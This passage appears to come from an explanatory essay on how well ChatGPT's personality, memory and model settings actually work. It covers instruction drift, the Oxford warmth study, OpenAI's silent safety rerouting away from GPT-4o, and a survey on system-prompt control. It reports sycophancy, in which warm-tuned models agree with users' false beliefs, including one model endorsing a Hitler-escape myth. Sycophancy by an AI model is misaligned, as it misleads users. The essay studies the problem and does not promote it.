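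A model that follows an instruction at first may stop following it later in the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues gave chatbots their own system prompts, had them talk in pairs, and checked during the conversations whether each still followed its prompt. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. The researchers linked this drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text, because the system prompt received less attention as the conversation grew.

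Both models are now very old, and newer ones probably keep following instructions for much longer. But the problem had not disappeared by August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If the effects of safety training can weaken over a long exchange, ChatGPT might also stop following a preference for fewer emojis. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try" to apply the chosen characteristics in the current chat and new ones. Users who notice the style slipping can repeat the request, which puts it back among the most recent text.

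### Warmth and accuracy

OpenAI's statement that characteristics leave capabilities unchanged seems to conflict with a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model) to write more warmly and compared each with its original version.

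*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes a study that made models warmer through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired style. The researchers evaluated more than 400,000 responses on subjects such as medical advice, false information and conspiracy theories. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

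In one example, a user thinks that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the mistake and gave the date of Hitler's death in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that declassified documents supported the idea.

The Oxford press release describes the main result as 10% to 30% more mistakes, which is not the same as an error rate 10 to 30 percentage points higher. If a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and a warmer version gets 30 wrong, the error rate rises by 10 percentage points, but the warmer version makes 50% more mistakes.

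The typical effect may also be smaller than the headline range. PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* reports that the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, 60% larger than without the emotional context. That implies an ordinary gap of about 7.4 points, though the figures probably average over different tasks. Errors increased most for users who expressed sadness, who may also be the most likely to want a warm answer.

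Two checks support the view that warmth was responsible, rather than damage from the extra training. Models trained to be colder were as accurate as the originals or slightly more accurate. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not worn away their safeguards.

Fine-tuning, however, changes a model's internal parameters and so affects every answer, whereas a ChatGPT setting probably adds an instruction without changing the parameters. A model instructed to be warm still has whatever training its developers gave it in staying accurate, and OpenAI may have trained its models specifically to be both warm and accurate.

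In the preprint, Ibrahim (2025) also reports that system prompts alone, when designed to elicit warmth, had comparable but less consistent effects. This finding matters more for ChatGPT's users than the main result because it is closer to what the Warmth menu probably does. It still isn't a test of that menu, because the researchers wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o is several generations behind the models that answered in December 2026.

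In a related study of emotions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a model towards joy could make it less resistant to false statements planted in a question, less careful about privacy and more biased in its preferences. They report this for steered models in general, including those steered by training or through their internal activity as well as by prompts.

OpenAI's statement may still be literally true. A capability is something a model can do, and a warm model that agrees Hitler escaped to Argentina can presumably still give the date of his death if asked directly. But a user who reads "the same capabilities" will reasonably expect equally accurate answers, and the Oxford results give reason to doubt that. OpenAI could easily settle this by asking its current models the same few thousand questions with warmth set to More, Default and Less, and publishing the error rates.

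Until then, people who want facts risk little by choosing less warmth, since the colder models in the Oxford study did at least as well as the originals. Those who like the warmer style could use it for conversation and check important answers in a chat with the default setting.

Memory may have a similar side effect. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Users who turn on memory to save typing are unlikely to expect it to affect how readily ChatGPT agrees with them.

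### When another model answered for GPT-4o

Some people were very attached to GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because users protested. The users who were attached to GPT-4o had chosen it about as deliberately as a setting allows.

In late September, users noticed that some replies no longer sounded like GPT-4o. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. The system could send messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It routed each message separately, so the next reply might come from GPT-4o again. ChatGPT did not announce the switch, but it would name the active model if asked.

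OpenAI had announced the plan on September 2 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, but not where users would see it as they typed. The company said it would soon route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A week before the announcement, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

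Users objected that they were adults, that they were paying for access to GPT-4o, and that the system reacted to ordinary emotional remarks, not just emergencies. Some felt punished for being open about their feelings. Many were angriest that no notice appeared in the conversation.

The contingency (ΔP) between choosing GPT-4o and getting an answer from it remained close to 1 for ordinary messages but was 0 for messages that the system rerouted. Users who didn't know about the rerouting could easily have misread the result, thinking that GPT-4o had suddenly turned cold or that they had said something wrong. As on the Asiana flight, the automation had stopped acting on a setting without the person's knowledge, but here the cause was OpenAI's decision rather than the user's own action.

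The case for switching models is fairly strong when someone is in danger. The Oxford study, published the following spring, adds a little support because warm versions of models including GPT-4o did worst with sad users. It doesn't show that the ordinary GPT-4o was unsafe for them. The case for switching silently is much weaker, because a line above the reply could have told users that a different model had answered, with almost no effort. That might have upset a person in distress, but finding out later did too.

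In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to respond better to distress and began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to it. ChatGPT continued to tell users which model was active only when they asked. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users could no longer select GPT-4o, which ended the mismatch between the selected model and the one that answered, at least for that model. Users can control which model answers only among those OpenAI continues to offer.

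### How much control people want

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts. Most used AI at least weekly, and only 11.9% didn't know system prompts existed. After seeing real examples, 78.9% said they wanted some influence over them, 12.8% wanted none, and 8.3% would rather just know how companies design the prompts.

The most popular options were setting a prompt according to one's preferences (20.2%), choosing between presets (14.7%) and letting the prompt adapt automatically (13.8%). Only nine people (8.3%) wanted to edit the prompt without restrictions. One participant did not want to act as a developer and said, "I would not feel confident on what my changes would do". Given the Oxford results, that worry is reasonable even for a change as small as asking for more warmth.

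ChatGPT's custom instructions, personalities and memory already offer something like all three of the popular options. But these settings work within OpenAI's instructions, which users cannot read or change. About 89% of participants wanted some transparency about such instructions, at least in certain situations, even though 73% accepted that publishing system prompts could create security risks.

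The survey probably overstates how much people think about this. Respondents read an explanation of system prompts and saw examples before they were asked whether they would like a say, which is easy to agree to. People who say they want control may also not use it, as the low use of the Twitter slider suggests. Still, the preference for limited control fits the forecasting experiments, in which people cared about being able to adjust a model but were content with small adjustments.

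Neumann and colleagues asked people what they wanted, not whether they believed their present settings worked, and measured no outputs. The Oxford team measured outputs but not what users believed about them. Khurana and colleagues measured both felt control and results for two copilots, but the copilots carried out single tasks and had no lasting settings. To find out whether people judge ChatGPT's settings correctly, researchers could give some users a working Warmth menu and others a placebo, ask both groups how much control they feel, and score the replies for warmth and accuracy. Users would probably notice a change in warmth within a few messages. They would be much less likely to notice a few extra errors, because people usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask.
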